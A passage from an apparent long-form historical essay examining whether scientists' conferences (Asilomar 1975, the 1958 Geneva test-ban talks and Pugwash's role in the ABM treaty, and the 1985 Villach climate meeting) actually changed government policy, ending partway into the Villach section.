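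The other idea that helped was the British biologist Sydney Brenner's proposal to breed "disarmed" bacteria, plasmids and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. This would add a biological barrier to the physical one provided by cabinets and air filters. High-containment laboratories were scarce and expensive, and Berg had already spent tens of thousands of dollars modifying his own. But the scientists at the conference knew how to make weakened bacteria, and they started planning the work during the breaks.

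Fear also played a part. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, alarmed the audience by explaining that courts could hold scientists liable for harm from their experiments and that the Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces. The organisers had just drafted a provisional statement, which they wanted to issue as their own because they doubted it would win a vote. Brenner forced votes the next day. Participants voted on each section by a show of hands, and the main recommendations passed almost unanimously. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' statement.

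How freely the participants voted is disputed. Grace reports, at second hand, that Cohen and Boyer later described an atmosphere so unpleasant that people were afraid to say what they thought. The organisers also edited the statement after the conference, which annoyed some participants. Even if the consensus was real, the participants agreed only on a remedy and how to revise it, not on how large the danger was or what exactly would cause it.

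### A frog's DNA under the rules

In 1973, before there were any rules, Boyer, Cohen and John Morrow copied DNA from the frog *Xenopus* in *E. coli*. If another laboratory wanted to insert random fragments of frog DNA into the same bacterium, the experiment would fall into the third category of the 1974 letter, so the researchers could go ahead but should think hard first.

At Asilomar a separate group dealt with animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. It used the plasmid group's scale and reasoned that DNA from mammals is more dangerous than DNA from lower animals, because viruses pass more easily between closely related species. Since frogs are only distantly related to humans, the summary statement allows the frog experiment in a "low risk" laboratory with the safest available host. In such a laboratory, nobody may suck liquid into a pipette by mouth, only laboratory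 staff may enter, and any step likely to produce a spray must be done in a safety cabinet.

The same experiment with monkey DNA would move up to moderate risk. The researchers would need gloves, filtered vacuum lines, lower air pressure than in the surrounding rooms, and a host shown to have limited ability to grow outside the laboratory. Work on the gene for a poisonous frog's toxin would have to wait, because the list of experiments to defer included toxin genes.

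The NIH tightened the requirements for the frog experiment. It defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. Its draft, the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, required P2 and an EK2 host for experiments with DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs. P2 roughly matched Asilomar's low level. An EK2 host was one weakened so that the foreign DNA would survive under natural conditions in fewer than one in 100 million cells.

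If a researcher accidentally swallowed 1,000 such bacteria, the chance that even one would pass on the frog DNA would be below 1 in 100,000. But a litre of dense culture can hold around a trillion bacteria, and at the same rate, up to 10,000 of them might pass it on if someone poured the culture down the drain. This is one reason to want physical barriers as well.

When the draft came out, no EK2 host existed. Donald Brown, who had chaired the animal DNA group at Asilomar, complained that the requirement amounted to an indefinite moratorium on such work. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reports that by January 1977 the NIH had certified a weakened strain, χ1776, for use with either of two plasmids, as well as one modified virus. At Asilomar, "safest available" could have meant an ordinary laboratory strain, but under the draft the frog researchers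 would have had to wait for the NIH's certification.

### Why the NIH could turn advice into rules

The NIH had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at the request of Berg's group, and the committee first met immediately after Asilomar. Many biologists thought its summer 1975 draft was weaker than what the conference had agreed. Berg objected, 48 biologists signed a protest, and Science for the People, in *Gene Implantation*, accused the committee of violating the spirit of the meeting. In December the committee made the draft stricter. The episode suggests that the conference itself had an effect, because its published statement gave critics a standard for judging the draft.

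Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, then held a public hearing in February 1976 before a second committee that included ethicists, students, a judge and a former presidential adviser on consumer affairs. Some speakers raised larger questions. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned that nobody could get an organism back once it had escaped. The philosopher Daniel Callahan thought the "worriers" should get the benefit of the doubt, though he found the proposed rules reasonable.

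Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. In its announcement, NIH (1976) traced them to the Asilomar recommendations and said that the recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions. This is close to what Collier calls a smoking gun, because NIH named the source of its rules. The guidelines also prohibited, for the time being, the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA, a subject the conference had avoided.

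The NIH had no legal power to regulate, but it funded the research. The rules applied to its own laboratories and to those of its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 in all. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the affair, the ethicist LeRoy Walters points out that most of the money for this research was federal, so researchers knew they could lose their funding if they broke the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation. The NIH penalised him on his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years.

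The guidelines did not bind companies, and the original version covered only NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies mostly complied anyway, in part because they could afford the precautions. They later had another reason to comply when the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve only recombinant products whose developers had followed the guidelines.

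Containment also suited the NIH. University committees could check whether a laboratory had the right safety cabinet and bacterial strain, but they could not have decided whether society wanted the technology. The NIH was badly placed to decide that itself because it was promoting the research it now supervised.

Britain reached a similar framing by a different legal route. Its Health and Safety Commission could enforce the rules in university, government and industrial laboratories, and a new advisory group judged experiments case by case. The framing evidently did not depend on an agency that could withhold grants, although the American form of it did.

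### Cambridge, Congress and the loosening of the rules

The argument continued after the guidelines came out. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, the city council temporarily banned the research and appointed a review board of seven citizens, a doctor and the city's health commissioner. In 1977, after long public hearings, the city passed an ordinance that allowed the research but required additional containment and health monitoring.

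The board was much freer than the Asilomar participants to say no, but its members asked for more containment instead. They may have done so because the scientists' framing was sensible, or because the scientists' proposal was the only detailed one in circulation by 1977. Peterson's account fits either explanation. Other cities that passed ordinances also mostly added to the NIH rules.

Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed. The sponsors disagreed among themselves, and scientists lobbied to keep the subject with the NIH. Berg thinks the prospect of commercial products finally made people lose interest in a ban. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy" and "making it in private". The NIH responded by widening its committee, and from 1979 a third of the 25 members were non-scientists.

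By then the rules were already loosening, as the conference had intended. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and laboratories reported no escapes. By about 1982 little oversight remained, and local institutions handled it. Walters estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

Some of those who had urged caution came to think the rules changed too slowly. By 1979, Singer worried that the committee was becoming a "ponderous" regulator, and within two years some of the Asilomar organisers were backing proposals to make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson saw a more basic problem, which was that the restrictions had limited the experiments that could have shown how large the risks were.

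### Did the missing questions come back?

Luis Campos, a historian of the 1975 conference, distinguishes three ways people have remembered it: as a model of scientific responsibility, as a needless interruption of research, and as an elitist attempt to escape oversight. Critics who take the last view argue that the issues the scientists left out in 1975 came back in the disputes over genetically modified crops.

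Those disputes included wrecked field trials, consumer boycotts, import restrictions and a case at the World Trade Organization, according to Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha's article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They argue that people around the world were reopening questions about ecology, ownership, farmers' livelihoods and food security that Asilomar had closed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, makes a related argument in a *Science* editorial, summarised by the Ford School of Public Policy in *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025). She argues that governments and civil society groups in poorer countries saw the issue differently, contested patents on modified crops and in some cases banned the crops, and that Western scientists dismissed their reasons. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut thinks Asilomar's lasting legacy is its approach to self-regulation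 more than any particular rule, and that this approach has bred distrust.

The questions were missing at Asilomar and came up later, but it is more doubtful that they came up because Asilomar had left them out. Jasanoff and her co-authors link the two through the Reagan administration's decision to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws and leave the process largely alone. They see this decision as a continuation of the Asilomar view of risk. When officials approved the first field releases, activists had to sue to get an environmental impact statement.

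A session on farming at Asilomar, which nobody from the developing world attended, probably would not have prevented much of the later trouble over genetically engineered crops. The NIH prohibited the deliberate release of engineered organisms in 1976, so federal officials knew about the issue for years before they resolved it. Seed patents, trade rules and Monsanto's market power would also have caused trouble whatever the biologists had discussed. The evidence better supports the criticism that Asilomar helped establish whom governments consult first.

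Berg and Baltimore both defend the narrow agenda. They say the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific issues, and that the format doesn't suit nonscientific disputes, such as the one over stem cells. The narrow agenda does seem to explain how the participants reached agreement, since they barely agreed on containment and would probably not have agreed on weapons or patents as well. But Berg and Baltimore also concede a good deal to the critics, who object to treating such a meeting as a model for nonscientific decisions.

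A narrow agenda is easier to defend when people can raise the remaining questions elsewhere. According to Peterson, the leading researchers told colleagues with wider concerns to pursue them in other forums. Congress was the most obvious one, but scientists lobbied against the bills there.

The other defence is that the feared harms never appeared. Grace agrees that recombinant research turned out to be fairly safe, but this is weak evidence that the precautions worked. If the organisms were harmless, no precaution was necessary, and the disabled bacteria later proved hardier than their designers had believed. The safety record doesn't show that caution was foolish either, given how little anyone knew in 1975. It also doesn't address objections unrelated to laboratory safety, such as a farmer's objection to a patent on seed.

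### Later attempts at an Asilomar

Scientists still turn to Asilomar as a precedent when a new technique alarms them. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore called for a halt to changes in the human genome that children would inherit. CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing DNA, had made such changes feasible. Two months later the American science and medicine academies announced an international summit on gene editing and cited Asilomar as a guide.

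The International Summit on Human Gene Editing met in Washington in December 2015. Its organising committee concluded that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for reproduction until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. The second condition has no counterpart in the 1975 Asilomar statement. It is also much harder to check than a laboratory precaution such as an air filter, and the committee had no means of enforcing it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. In 1974, by contrast, only a handful of laboratories could do the recombinant DNA experiments then under debate, and their researchers mostly knew one another.

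AI researchers held a conference at Asilomar in 2017, and biologists returned there in February 2025 for a summit called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". More than 300 people came, at least twice as many as in 1975, among them social scientists, regulators, artists and a group of 60 younger participants. The programme covered much of what the 1975 organisers had excluded, including biological weapons and the use of engineered organisms in bodies and in the open environment.

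Because there were so many subjects and kinds of participant, the organisers invited participants to draft their own statements, called "entreaties", rather than seek a single agreed text. The organisers would publish any entreaty signed by at least 30 people, about a tenth of those present. This leaves room for dissent, but an official looking for guidance would have to choose among the entreaties. Cernea Clark reports that participants in the talks on environmental release agreed more on the need for an inclusive process than on where to draw regulatory lines, and that some participants were frustrated. Joff Silberg, a biologist who attended, described the meeting as the first stage of a longer effort that others would continue.

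The conditions on federal grants that had made the first Asilomar effective were also weaker by 2025. Walters reports that between 1986 and 1995, federal spending on American health research roughly doubled to $13.4 billion, while industry spending tripled to $18.6 billion. Grant conditions therefore cover a smaller share of the research than they did in 1976. The new administration was also cutting federal grants while the 2025 summit was meeting.

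## Did meetings between scientists bring about nuclear arms control?

Scientists who wanted to limit nuclear weapons had to convince two hostile governments, each of which expected the other to cheat, whereas the biologists at Asilomar mainly had to convince one agency that already funded their work. According to Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025), many people credit the Pugwash conferences with laying the foundations for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty on missile defence. For the test ban, though, the best-documented meeting is an official one held in Geneva in 1958.

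### A test ban becomes a question of detection

Opponents of nuclear tests objected that they spread radioactive fallout and helped the nuclear powers build better weapons. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, attributes the 1963 treaty to concern about harm to people and the environment. The experts at Geneva instead discussed whether secret tests could be detected.

The American government had chosen monitoring as the problem to solve before the experts met. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, traces this choice to 1946, when the United States began to insist that arms control without inspection was worthless. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and arrange controls later. In 1957 both sides suggested a test ban as a manageable first step, but President Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists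 had agreed on a monitoring system. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that this was a delaying tactic and that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he gave way in May 1958. By then the United States had outlined a monitoring network with stations inside the Soviet Union and China. The State Department has since published part of that outline.

Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, leaned towards a nuclear test ban, but the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed one. The American delegation included an opponent of a ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, the physicist James Fisk. Dulles told reporters that the delegates would treat detection as a "purely scientific technical matter".

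In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, Scoville writes that the Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to get a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. They then asked for a day's delay, "obviously to obtain instructions", and accepted a technical agenda.

### How the experts arrived at 170 posts

Experts from four countries in each bloc met for about seven weeks. They agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris could reveal even a small explosion in the lower atmosphere. Underground explosions were harder to identify because only seismic waves reveal them at a distance, and earthquakes produce seismic waves too.

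The most reliable way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on every side, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so a station that records an initial pull has recorded an earthquake. This movement is often faint, and the Western scientists wanted five well-placed stations to see it clearly. The number of stations needed therefore depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify.

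| Plan | Monitoring posts | Underground events it could identify, by Western estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | 5% at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5, 90% at 20 |
| First Western design | About 650 | 90% at 1 kiloton |
| Agreed network | 160 to 170 on land, about 10 on ships | 90% at 5 kilotons, few at 1 |

A kiloton is the energy released by exploding a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. The experts raised the detection threshold from one kiloton to five, which cut the monitoring network in the Western design to about a quarter of its size.

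Nobody in Washington had chosen the five-kiloton threshold. Drawing on interviews with Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved, Jacobson and Stein (1966) report in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that the delegates' instructions gave no guidance on it, and that Fisk tried and failed to find out whether his government could accept the risk. He suggested listing all three plans with their strengths and limits, which would have left the choice to governments, but Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, would accept only a report that recommended one. For the next three years, diplomats treated 170 to 180 posts as the fixed basis for negotiation. This is good evidence that the meeting mattered, because the figure came out of bargaining in Geneva and has no obvious earlier source.

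The agreed network would have put 15 to 20 posts in the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff. Inspectors would still have had to visit the sites of 20 to 100 unexplained events a year, of five kilotons or more, that might have been explosions. According to *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, December 1958), a team might have had to search 40 to 80 square miles each time.

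Scientific argument sometimes changed minds at the conference. When the Soviet delegates overestimated how far away a post could detect the sound of an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations from real tests, and the Soviet side accepted their shorter ranges. Other agreements look more like diplomacy. For several weeks, the Soviet delegates resisted the use of aircraft to collect debris, apparently while they waited for instructions, and then accepted it. Scoville counted this as a political concession, along with their acceptance of posts on Soviet soil and of the principle of inspection.

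### The evidence from one explosion

The experts had based their seismic estimates on a single underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States completed another test series, Hardtack II, in which five underground explosions produced useful seismic records. American negotiators announced in January 1959 that small explosions were much harder to identify than the experts had thought. The Soviet government refused for months to consider the new data, but in November it sent its seismologists to another meeting in Geneva.

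At the talks, the American and Soviet delegations fitted different curves to data from the same explosions. The Americans related seismic magnitude, *M*, to explosive yield in kilotons, *Y*, by the formula *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and got *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. For a one-kiloton explosion the logarithm is zero, so the predicted magnitudes are 3.65 and 4.2. This small gap is important because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The American formula implied about 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet delegation first estimated 7,400 and finally 3,000, while the 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

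The Americans also brought a new theory, developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military. It implied that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A country could then test a bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima without the network detecting it. The Soviet experts replied that a cavity would make little difference or might even strengthen the signal.

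Barth found that each scientist's position at the 1959 meeting matched his nationality, but he found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had orders to disagree. The best evidence against simple partisanship is Hans Bethe, an American physicist who supported a test ban. In 1958 he had presented a paper arguing that an explosion could not be muffled in this way. A year later he defended the new theory that it could, although this damaged the case for a ban.

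The delegations also disagreed about the status of their 1958 report. Fedorov treated it as a binding agreement, and the Americans treated it as an estimate that new data could overturn. Asilomar's organisers avoided this problem by saying from the start that their standards should change as knowledge advanced. It is harder to leave figures open to revision when a rival government has made concessions in return for them.

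### What the 1963 treaty left out

In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties. One would have banned all tests and required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union called a pretext for spying. The other would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no inspectors or international monitoring posts. The Soviet Union rejected this draft too, because it left underground testing legal. After the Cuban missile crisis that October the governments tried again, and the treaty they signed in Moscow in August 1963 largely followed the second draft.

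Barth attributes the gap in the treaty to the failure to agree on how to detect small underground explosions. This probably explains much of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because the United States was willing to ban some tests that it could not reliably detect. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, told senators in 1962 that the country had only a very limited ability to detect explosions in outer space. It also could not have confirmed a test in a Soviet lake without inspectors. Jacobson and Stein explain that American officials included inland waters anyway because they did not want to test weapons in Lake Michigan. Underground testing, however, was still useful to them. Nitze said that scientists could study most of the important principles with explosions below three kilotons, which a country might hide. Mexico's ambassador to the disarmament talks, Luis Padilla Nervo,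 doubted that inspection was the basic obstacle and instead blamed prestige, domestic politics, suspicion and the hope of a military advantage.

Washington would have demanded verification even without the 1958 conference. The conference opened the way for formal negotiations, which began that October, and supplied the figures used in them, but the final treaty contains no monitoring posts. The treaty dealt fairly well with fallout, which the experts had not come to discuss, but did little to stop weapons development, since tests continued underground. The experts' dispute over seismic waves had a clearer effect on science, as the Defense Department increased federal spending on seismology research more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s.

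### Why a defence could be dangerous

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited weapons that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The reason for limiting them isn't obvious, since a missile that protects a city seems better than one that destroys it.

Suppose two countries have 200 nuclear missiles each, and one builds enough interceptors to stop 100. Its rival can now land only 100 missiles in a retaliatory attack instead of 200. The rival's simplest response is to build another 100 missiles, which probably costs less than the interceptors did. The first country now faces 300 missiles and wants more interceptors. If the rival isn't sure how well the interceptors work, it may assume the worst and build even more missiles.

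A crisis makes the problem worse. Say both countries have 200 missiles and 100 interceptors. A country that waits to be attacked can expect up to 100 missiles to get through. If it strikes first and destroys half of its rival's missiles on the ground, its interceptors can stop the remaining 100. Each government knows that the other can do the same sum, so both have a reason to strike early. (The numbers are invented, and no real defence has worked this well.)

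Many soldiers found these arguments perverse. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote that most senior American officers found such theories "odd". One implication was that the United States should perhaps leave its own cities undefended. The idea of making first strikes less attractive was also foreign to Soviet military planners, because they still hoped to strike first if war seemed imminent.

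### From American strategists to Soviet scientists

Economists, physicists and political scientists in the United States worked out most of this theory between about 1958 and 1960, at RAND and at universities such as Harvard and MIT. They assumed nuclear weapons would exist for a long time and asked which kinds made war more likely. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control, and the expanded edition sold out a printing of 20,000 copies. Several of these experts also advised presidents. Jerome Wiesner, later John F. Kennedy's science adviser, had worked on a government study of defence against nuclear attack, which convinced him that no defence could really protect the population.

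The Pugwash conferences gave the Americans a chance to make the argument to Soviet scientists. In early 1964, at the conference in Udaipur, India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a 2022 case study that relies heavily on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of such arguments that January but became more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who knew him attributed the change to informal meetings between the conferences.

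Contacts made at Pugwash also led to the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, known as the Doty group after the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, which met for ten years from 1965. This history fits well with Cross's hypothesis that small, repeated, informal meetings are more persuasive. Soviet leaders were paying some attention by 1967. They noticed when a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits at a Pugwash conference that year and a military official from his delegation argued against them. Soviet officials attended the study group's meeting that December.

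Neither government had stopped building missile defences. The Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be an anti-ballistic missile in Moscow in November 1964. The United States planned a light nationwide system called Sentinel, then replaced it with Safeguard, mainly to protect missile silos. American scientists campaigned against both American systems. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke publicly on military matters opposed it.

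The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against ballistic missiles. It allowed each country two defense sites, which they reduced to one in 1974. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Adler argues that a community of American experts made this treaty possible. They supplied the theory, which the American government adopted as the basis for negotiations and which spread to the Soviet Union. He does not claim that Soviet and American scientists worked out the danger together. The Pugwash case study also found no evidence that the idea came from the conferences. The most one can plausibly claim, then, is that Pugwash brought an American definition of the problem to people in Moscow who would otherwise have ignored it. The physicist Frank von Hippel made roughly this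 claim in *Arms control physics* (1989), writing that persuading Soviet scientists contributed to the treaty.

### Would the Soviet Union have signed anyway?

Soviet leaders had several reasons to sign that did not depend on the strategic argument, and Adler himself lists some of them. The leaders thought the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted formal recognition as an equal power and better relations with the West, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. They also realised that missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, were changing the strategic balance. Such missiles make a defence much easier to overwhelm.

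Technical failure may have mattered even more. Existing Soviet missile defence projects had gone badly, and by 1972 internal assessments were pessimistic. If the leaders believed missile defence would not work, they would lose little by giving it up and would gain a diplomatic success. Leonid Brezhnev, who had succeeded Khrushchev, and his prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, wanted an arms control agreement.

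Soviet leaders could also have heard the strategic argument from American officials. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, presented it to Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin rejected it. This is a problem for the claim that either American officials or Soviet scientists persuaded the Soviet leadership, because apparently neither McNamara nor anything Kosygin's own scientists had told him in the three years since Udaipur had convinced him. The Soviet position changed later, when the technical problems were clearer.

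Evangelista's case for the scientists' influence rests on access, timing and language. Soviet participants in Pugwash had personal and institutional connections to the top leaders, and the government later used the strategic argument in public and in private talks. Cowles used the same kinds of evidence to link industrialists to the European single market. The language is the weakest evidence, because a government may adopt the other side's vocabulary to get a deal. Evidence that scientists appealed directly to the leaders is very limited.

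The case study treats two explanations as about equally likely. In one, all the leaders' technical advisers had given up on missile defence, and the leaders would have accepted limits whatever the scientists said about strategy. In the other, some advisers were still optimistic about missile defence, and the scientists' warnings were crucial. On these odds, the chance that the scientists made the decisive difference is at most about half, and less if American officials could have given the same warnings. The study still calls the episode a "proof of concept" for unofficial dialogue, which one reader challenged in the comments. Its author told another reader that Pugwash was probably not necessary for a treaty, but may have been necessary for the Soviet side to propose such extensive limits.

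That claim is easier to defend, but the author chose the case because it looked like a big success. It shows what an unofficial dialogue might achieve at its best. A typical one may achieve less, which matters to anyone considering similar talks between American and Chinese experts on AI.

### Access without influence

Scientists with better access to political leaders had already failed to change nuclear policy. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr met both Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to urge them to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project, hoping to prevent an arms race. Churchill was hostile, but Roosevelt said he agreed. The following month the two leaders secretly decided to keep the project hidden and put Bohr under surveillance. In 1945 Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan, but the petition may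 never have reached him.

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis tell these stories in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*. They conclude that prestige, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough to affect decisions reliably, and that people who want to do so must make the decisions themselves. Langosco (2022), reviewing the report in *Linkpost*, accepts only the weaker claim that would-be advisers need to understand the institutions they hope to influence.

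Four failures during and just after a war cannot show that scientists' advice never works, but they do weaken an important step in the argument for Pugwash's influence. Historians would like to find evidence of a meeting between Soviet scientists and Brezhnev like the one Bohr had with Roosevelt, but Bohr's meeting led to nothing. In 1972, by contrast, the leaders already had reasons to want what the scientists recommended.

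### What the archives would have to show

Soviet secrecy makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the conferences were private and the organisation complex. Some documents would help a great deal if historians could find them:

- A letter or memorandum in which a Pugwash participant, or a senior scientist who had talked to one, made the strategic argument to Brezhnev or the Soviet arms control commission before they settled their negotiating position. It would be close to a smoking gun if the leaders then repeated the argument in a closed meeting, with no Americans to impress.
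- Engineers' reports to the leadership from about 1967 to 1971. If every report said that missile defence was hopeless, the scientists' strategic argument was probably unnecessary. Optimistic reports would make technical failure a poor explanation for the leaders' decision.
- Budget papers that show whether the money saved was large enough to discuss, and whether anyone discussed it.
- Soviet notes of conversations with American officials. If the argument first appears there as something McNamara said, Pugwash was at most a second source.

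Reports on the conferences by Soviet security officials would show what reached the government, but not whether anyone believed it.

### Managing arsenals or abolishing them

Arms control experts wanted to make nuclear weapons less likely to be used, whereas many people had earlier wanted to get rid of them. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian governments proposed eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025). Scientists on the wartime bomb project had argued for international control, and some for world government, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project scientists believed the way we get out alive*.

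By 1960 these aims had lost ground, partly because negotiations over them had failed and partly because of political pressure. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the FBI and a congressional committee pursued members of the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had lobbied for civilian control of nuclear technology, and smeared several of them as communist sympathisers. Other scientists who favoured disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. Pugwash, whose founding manifesto called for an end to the arms race, still included supporters of abolition, but the experts who shaped the American negotiating position focused mostly on how to keep two large arsenals stable.

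That question leaves out whether a government may threaten to destroy another country's cities at all. It also makes deep cuts look risky. In the invented example, a country with 100 interceptors could stop everything fired by a rival with only 100 missiles. The treaty against defences removed this danger and could have made cuts easier, but it did not require any, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing rapidly after 1972. But the abolitionists did not win an agreement either, and more seats at Pugwash probably would not have got them one.

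Non-aligned countries had no delegates at the 1958 conference. Polish, Czechoslovak and Romanian experts attended but, in Scoville's account, contributed nothing of their own. Eight non-aligned countries joined the disarmament talks in 1962 and looked for compromises between the nuclear powers. The Western draft treaty of that August gave non-aligned states a larger part in monitoring. Burma's ambassador then proposed that the international commission, not the nuclear powers, should decide which suspicious events to inspect, but the Western governments refused. Joining the talks gave these countries some influence over the monitoring system, but not over who could order an inspection.

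People living near the test sites, in places such as the Marshall Islands and Kazakhstan, were not represented at Geneva either. The experts at Geneva discussed fallout mainly as evidence of nuclear tests. They calculated that ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect a one-kiloton explosion from debris that reached them 5 to 20 days later. The 1963 treaty spared many people further exposure, but it contains nothing about medical care or compensation for people harmed by earlier tests.

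## Did the 1985 Villach conference make climate change a political problem?

In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries (about 70 scientists, according to Hulme, 2025) spent a week in the Austrian town of Villach discussing how carbon dioxide and other gases would affect the climate. Less than seven years later, governments signed a climate convention. The International Science Council, whose predecessor co-sponsored the meeting, calls it "the spark that lit the fire that awakened the world's governments". The other two sponsors, both United Nations agencies, wrote in the preface to an early volume from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that Villach and later meetings "laid the foundation" for what followed. The sponsors have an obvious reason to think so, but Hulme reports in *Framing ‘the Climate Issue’ 40 Years After the 1985 Villach Conference* that many people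 hold this view.

Historians can test this claim more easily than the claims about Pugwash, because the conference published its conclusions and several participants have given interviews. Franz used both. She found that the scientists at Villach said little new about the climate but gave governments much bolder advice than earlier groups had. Some of their conclusions appeared in a widely read UN report. Governments then set up their own panel, partly because American officials disliked how the Villach group had worked. The convention did not include the numerical targets that experts proposed over the next few years.

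### The same warming, sooner

The usual way to compare climate assessments is to ask how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its level before industrialisation. Franz found almost the same answer throughout the period:

| Assessment | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C |
| First Villach conference, 1980 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C |
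| US Environmental Protection Agency, 1983 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C |
| Interim Villach conference, 1983 | 1.5 to 4 °C |
| Background report for the 1985 conference | 1.5 to 5.5 °C |
| Villach conference, 1985 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C |

The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin directed the background report. His team had better methods than earlier assessors, but they widened the range of uncertainty and expected carbon dioxide to build up somewhat more slowly than the 1980 conference had. They estimated that it would double in 2050 at the earliest and possibly not until after 2100. The Villach participants were slightly more cautious still, writing that the warming so far was consistent with the rise in greenhouse gases but that nobody could rigorously attribute it to that rise.

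The expected date of the warming moved closer because the scientists now also counted methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The participants concluded that all the gases together could have the effect of doubled carbon dioxide as early as 2030. As a simplified example, which ignores the gases that had built up before 1985, suppose carbon dioxide alone would take 90 years, from 1985 to 2075, to add a certain amount of warming. If the other gases add as much warming each year as carbon dioxide does, the same total arrives in 45 years, in 2030. Jill Jäger, an environmental scientist who was there, remembered a problem that had seemed a century away "coming within the next generation". James Bruce, the Canadian official who chaired the conference, called the other gases its "biggest buzz".

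Scientists had been publishing on greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide since at least 1975, a decade before Villach, and in 1983 a panel of the US National Research Council had argued that researchers and policymakers should look beyond carbon dioxide. The wider definition of the problem did not last, and discussion soon went back almost entirely to carbon dioxide and fossil fuels. Cattle and rice paddies emit methane, so one would expect ranchers and rice farmers to appear in the later debates if the wider definition had held, but Franz found no sign of them. The other gases seem to have mattered mainly as a reason to act quickly.

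The advice changed much more. In 1980 a conference with the same sponsors had judged it premature to plan how to manage carbon dioxide and asked for research. The 1985 group told governments that their policies on energy and fossil fuels could profoundly affect how fast the world warmed. It asked the sponsors to set up a task force and, if necessary, to start considering a global convention. It also warned that people planning dams, farms and coastal defences could no longer rely on past climate records. *Villach Konferenz*, a chronicle entry by Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), instead quotes the conference's prediction that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring greater warming than any in human history.

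### Why these scientists went further

The 1983 American panel knew about the other gases and still recommended research rather than action, so the earlier date can't be the whole explanation.

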